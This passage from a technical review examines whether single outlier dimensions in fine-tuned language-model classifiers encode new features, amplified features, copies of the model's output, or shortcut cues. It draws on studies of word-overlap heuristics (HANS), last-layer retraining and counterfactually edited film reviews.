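Reinforcement learning can also produce a dominant direction in weight changes, as distinct from activations. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest rank-one part of the change to each weight matrix and scaled it up. The resulting models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy on average. A rank-one change uses one vector to compute a weighted sum of a matrix's inputs, then adds that multiple of a second fixed vector to the output. Each matrix has its own pair of vectors, so the hidden states can still vary in many directions. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the rank-one part makes up little of the total weight change, and that dropping the rest usually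 harms other abilities. Cai and colleagues did not find the same dominance after supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training used for the text classifiers.

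## Whether the dimension is a new feature, an amplified one or a shortcut

Rudman and colleagues conclude that some models adapt a few existing outlier dimensions to store knowledge about a task. The accuracies they report fit this explanation, but also several others.

### Four readings

Fine-tuning may have formed a feature that the pre-trained model lacked. This is most plausible for tasks that have little to do with predicting the next word. A language model has to track the tone of a review to continue it well, but predicting the next word does not obviously require detecting whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

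Alternatively, fine-tuning may have amplified information that was already there. A few passes over the training data leave little time to build a new computation, but they may be enough to widen an existing gap between the classes.

The coordinate could also be an output copy, which encodes the model's decision just before the head outputs it. The head receives only the sentence embedding, so the decision must be readable from that embedding, and finding it there reveals little about how the model reached it.

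Finally, the coordinate may carry a shortcut, since using any cue that predicts the label in the training data lowers the loss. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suggest treating a cue as spurious if changing it does not change the correct label. For example, changing the film's genre from horror to romance in a negative review doesn't make the review positive.

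These readings can be true together because they describe different properties of the signal. "New" and "amplified" describe where it came from, "output copy" describes its place in the computation, and "shortcut" describes the evidence behind it. A shortcut can therefore be new or amplified, and a last-layer coordinate can copy the model's decision whether that decision is based on a new feature, an old one or a misleading cue.

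It also follows that a coordinate is not a shortcut just because the classification loss produced it. The gradient pushes the two classes apart whatever evidence the model uses to distinguish them, and would do so even on data without misleading cues. The loss favors the real feature over a cue only through training examples where the two disagree, so it hardly favors either when there are few such examples.

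The table lists what each reading predicts. The first two rows assume that the feature is not itself a shortcut.

| Reading | Label decodable before fine-tuning? | Layer where the signal appears | Other data for the same task | Misleading cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | About as well as guessing | Layers that training changed most | Accurate | Accurate |
| Amplified feature | Clearly better than guessing | Same layers as before, with a wider gap | Accurate | Accurate |
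| Output copy | Not from this coordinate, except by luck | Last layers | As accurate as the full model | Same errors as the full model |
| Shortcut | As well as the cue allows | As early as the model can detect the cue | Near guessing if the cue is absent | Worse than guessing |

An output copy is hard to recognise on ordinary test data because an accurate model's decisions nearly match the labels. The model's mistakes are the informative examples, since an output copy should agree with the model on them, while a separate feature should sometimes agree with the label.

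### Label information before fine-tuning

There is good evidence that pre-trained models already contain sentiment information. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without fine-tuning them, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used template film reviews containing a positive or negative adjective and found the direction in five ways, such as taking the difference between the class averages. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other.

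They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They paired phrases of opposite sentiment from the film-review collection behind SST-2, then swapped only the component along the direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4B. A direction optimised for such swaps on the template sentences flipped 53.5% of the model's answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Directions from the other four methods flipped 12 to 17%. The test included only phrases the model classified correctly, so these rates may not hold for harder reviews.

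Fine-tuning on SST-2 therefore probably doesn't have to create a sentiment feature. But GPT-2's outlier coordinate may not have carried the signal before fine-tuning. The directions that Tigges and colleagues found were spread over many coordinates, and those near the middle of the network transferred best from template sentences to real reviews. If fine-tuning amplifies this existing signal, it must also concentrate much of it on the outlier coordinate by the last layer.

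For other tasks, the amount of task information present before fine-tuning varies. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* compares how well a small neural network can predict labels from BERT's last layer before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | BERT-small | 94.25 | 94.43 |
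| Grammatical relation between two words | BERT-small | 92.93 | 94.48 |
| Semantic role of a preposition | BERT-small | 74.22 | 74.57 |
| Semantic function of a preposition | BERT-small | 86.26 | 85.08 |
| Type of question (50 classes) | BERT-tiny | 68.12 | 84.04 |
| Type of question (50 classes) | BERT-small | 81.32 | 89.60 |
| Type of question (50 classes) | BERT-base | 85.24 | 90.36 |

Most of the information was present before fine-tuning. The gains are largest for question type, the only task that classifies whole sentences, especially in BERT-tiny, which has only two layers. Fine-tuning may therefore have created some new features, especially in small models. The network that predicts the labels has a hidden layer, so it may also compute distinctions that a linear head or a threshold could not extract from the original vectors.

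The same experiments also support amplification in BERT-base, the 12-layer model that Rudman and colleagues used. On all four word-level tasks, flat boundaries could separate the labels perfectly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning widened the gaps between labels but largely preserved which labels were close together and which were far apart. The correlation between the distances before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers.

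During part-of-speech training, the label averages moved mostly in the late layers. Along each of the two main directions, they moved by at most about 3 units in layer 2 and by up to 13 in layer 12. This is consistent with an amplified feature, but also with an output copy, which should form near the end of the network.

Fine-tuning can weaken information too. Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, and training on it shrank the gaps between all 40 preposition functions. Accuracy on those functions fell from 87.75% to 83.24%. Training on the related task of labelling preposition roles instead raised accuracy to 88.53%. The labels therefore influence which existing distinctions grow, as expected under the amplification reading.

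Fine-tuning may have to create more of the signal for sentence-pair tasks than for single-sentence ones. In the frozen RoBERTa that Wang and colleagues studied, the best single neuron with an untrained prompt was much less accurate on QNLI, a sentence-pair task, than on SST-2, a single-sentence task. Researchers could test directly whether a signal is new or amplified by measuring the accuracy of GPT-2's principal outlier dimension at each of the 12 layers, before and after fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues measured only the final vector.

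### Models that follow word overlap

The best-known shortcut in fine-tuned text classifiers involves MultiNLI (MNLI), a three-class inference task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Among the training pairs with complete overlap, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261.

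Their test set, HANS, includes many pairs where the rule fails. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Half of the templates support the rule or a narrower version of it, and half contradict it.

BERT and three older models were almost always right when the overlap rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 39% on one type of misleading pair but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. BERT probably did not fail for lack of grammatical information, since earlier work had found that the same pre-trained model handles subject–verb agreement well. But it could fit most of the training data without using that information.

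The weakness persists in recent experiments. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that BERT scores 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa scores 74.5%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

A much larger model can also learn the shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with a classification head on its last token, then trained it further on artificial pairs in which complete overlap always meant entailment. Accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs fell towards zero. Further training on unselected artificial pairs had no consistent effect, so the fall came from the exaggerated link between overlap and label.

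A shortcut can control a model's answers where it applies and still explain little of the model's overall accuracy. Complete overlap occurs in only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs. Negation words such as "never" are a more common cue. Of the pairs with one in the second sentence, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. But the best rule based on negation alone would classify only 38% of the training pairs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing and about 83% for BERT on test data.

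A single shortcut cue can explain a one-coordinate result only if the cue predicts the label at least as well as the coordinate does. GPT-2's top coordinate reaches 91.69% on SST-2, so the cue would have to match the label in nearly 92% of the reviews. A rare cue such as complete overlap could not do that, although a coordinate that combined many weak cues might reach that accuracy.

### Retraining only the classification head

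A model that follows a cue may still have better information in its embeddings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by freezing a fine-tuned model and replacing only its classification head. They trained the new head on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, where a group combines a label with the presence or absence of a cue. In MultiNLI, for example, one group is the entailing pairs with a negation word. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

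With BERT on MultiNLI, the new head raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the cue is a mention of a demographic group. Worst-group accuracy on it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, and average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The text embeddings did not change, so they already contained the information the new head used to improve worst-group accuracy, and the original head had given the cue too much weight.

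An extreme case comes from image classification. Each image combined an easy picture with a harder one, and in training both always matched the label. When the two pictures conflicted at test time, the networks followed the easy one and scored 0% on the worst group. In two of three versions of the task, a new linear classifier trained on the same features could still recover the harder picture's label well.

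Retraining the head can't repair a one-coordinate classifier, because it has no other coordinates to reweight. If that coordinate mixes sentiment with genre, moving the threshold doesn't separate them. Retraining could still help identify what a coordinate carries. If the new head gives GPT-2's principal outlier dimension much less weight than the old head did, that dimension probably carries the shortcut cue, but nobody has reported this comparison.

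Replacing the head does not always remove the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious cues.

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's classification head, with mixed results. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, kept those that affected the classifier's predictions, and balanced the retraining data on them. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. On MultiNLI, the new head lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points, did not improve robustness on HANS, and did badly on the worst group.

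They suggest that a new head cannot correct for sentence patterns that matter to three classes at once. The retraining data may also have contributed, since they seem to have drawn their balanced groups from the training set, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data works considerably better.

#### Why retraining works

Some researchers had reported that a new head helps even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training data. In December 2025, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested a possible explanation based on neural collapse. If the training embeddings of each class had collapsed to their average, that average would mostly reflect the largest groups, and the original head would be biased. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so gradient descent might find a fairer boundary between them, the one with the widest margin (the distance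 to the nearest examples).

The researchers concluded that strong neural collapse does not occur in normal training on MultiNLI and CivilComments. They trained BERT on these datasets and tracked the spread within classes relative to the spread between class averages, a ratio that approaches zero in neural collapse. The ratio fell in the first few passes through the data, then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. It also remained within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

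This conclusion may not apply to the sentence embedding alone. The vectors they analysed have 98,304 entries for MultiNLI and 168,960 for CivilComments, which are 128 and 220 times 768, the length of one token's vector in BERT. Each one therefore seems to join the vectors of all the tokens. BERT's head normally takes only the classification token's vector, which could be more collapsed than the rest.

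The estimates are also noisy, because the researchers computed each one from only three random vectors to save memory. With two classes, the averages differ along only one direction, so the standard deviation of an estimate is at least 82% of the true value. Adding entries cannot bring it below that, contrary to the researchers' argument that the error shrinks as the number of entries grows. Noise of this size would not hide a fall to nearly zero, so the lack of strong collapse in the joined vectors still looks fairly secure.

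The evidence did not support the other half of the explanation either. A group's smallest margin on held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments and between 0.21 and 0.50 on MultiNLI. The new heads were still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual training.

The researchers then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Replacing the head helped substantially only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when the held-out data was less balanced. Worst-group accuracy closely followed that of ordinary models trained at the same balance, with average correlations above 0.99 on CivilComments and about 0.80 on MultiNLI.

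Group balance therefore explains most of the method's success. Earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels improved the balance indirectly, such as by giving more weight to examples the original model got wrong. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and no version of retraining without group labels beat ordinary training.

The study does not explain how networks learn both the cue and the real feature, or how a better-balanced head changes the weights on them. These questions also matter for outlier dimensions, because a cue and a real feature could occupy separate coordinates or share one.

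### A film-review classifier with a genre cue

Suppose the training data has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Of the positive reviews, 90% are about romances and 10% about horror films. The proportions are reversed for the negative reviews. After fine-tuning, the principal outlier dimension takes only two values, 5 and −5. It could work in either of these ways:

- It follows sentiment but misreads 10% of the reviews in each class.
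- It follows genre without error, taking the value 5 for romances and −5 for horror films.

In both cases the class averages are 4 and −4, so the between-class variance is 16. The within-class variance is 9, so the total variance is 25. A threshold at zero classifies 90% of the reviews correctly. A new sample from the same source would give the same results, so measuring accuracy or variance on such data cannot show which version is correct.

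The versions differ on data where the link between genre and sentiment has changed.

| Test set | Sentiment coordinate | Genre coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Same source: 90% of positive reviews are about romances | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced: 50% of positive reviews are about romances | 90% | 50% |
| Reversed: 10% of positive reviews are about romances | 90% | 10% |

The reversed set is the clearest test. Reviews of restaurants or software would remove the genre cue, but their unfamiliar vocabulary might also make a real sentiment feature less accurate. A fall to 10% on the reversed set is harder to explain by unfamiliar text, which should push accuracy towards 50%.

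The rule must keep the threshold and direction it had on the original training data. Refitting it on the reversed set would reverse the inequality, turning the genre coordinate's 10% accuracy into 90% and hiding the shortcut.

A real dataset comes close to this reversed set. In the IMDB film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues studied, "romantic" tends to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and linear classifiers gave both words high weights. The researchers paid editors to reverse the sentiment of each review without making unnecessary changes. The editors left the genre words alone, so a positive review of a romance became a negative review of a romance.

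A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on the edited ones. BERT's score fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. With 19,000 training reviews, BERT still lost about 5 points, but training it on a mix of original and edited reviews removed the loss. These losses aren't due to genre alone, because the edited reviews also differ in style. The editors used sarcasm and other subtle devices, and another BERT model could tell edited from original reviews 77.3% of the time.

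BERT's small loss suggests that most of its accuracy on film reviews doesn't depend on cues like genre. Ravuru and Srivastava's results are consistent with this. They used a language model to remove surface patterns from SST-2 and IMDB reviews while preserving the sentiment, and none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. But this is weak evidence about genre, because the patterns were mostly sentiment words, which belong to the task, and Ravuru and Srivastava trained only one model per dataset.

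No known study has run a reversed-cue test on an outlier dimension. Rudman and colleagues tested their coordinates only on validation data for the same task. Testing GPT-2's top coordinate on the edited reviews would take little work, because the fine-tuned model and its threshold need no changes. If the full model classifies the same reviews correctly where the coordinate fails, the coordinate carries a cue that the model can override.

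A similar test on sentence pairs can check for reliance on word overlap. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so a one-coordinate classifier can be tested on it directly. The RTE models are poor candidates because several barely beat guessing. A model fine-tuned on MultiNLI with "contradiction" and "neither" merged would be better. McCoy and colleagues found that merging these labels gives similar results on HANS to training with three classes. If the model's best coordinate scores far below 50% on the pairs where word overlap is misleading, it carries the overlap shortcut, whether fine-tuning created that signal or amplified it.
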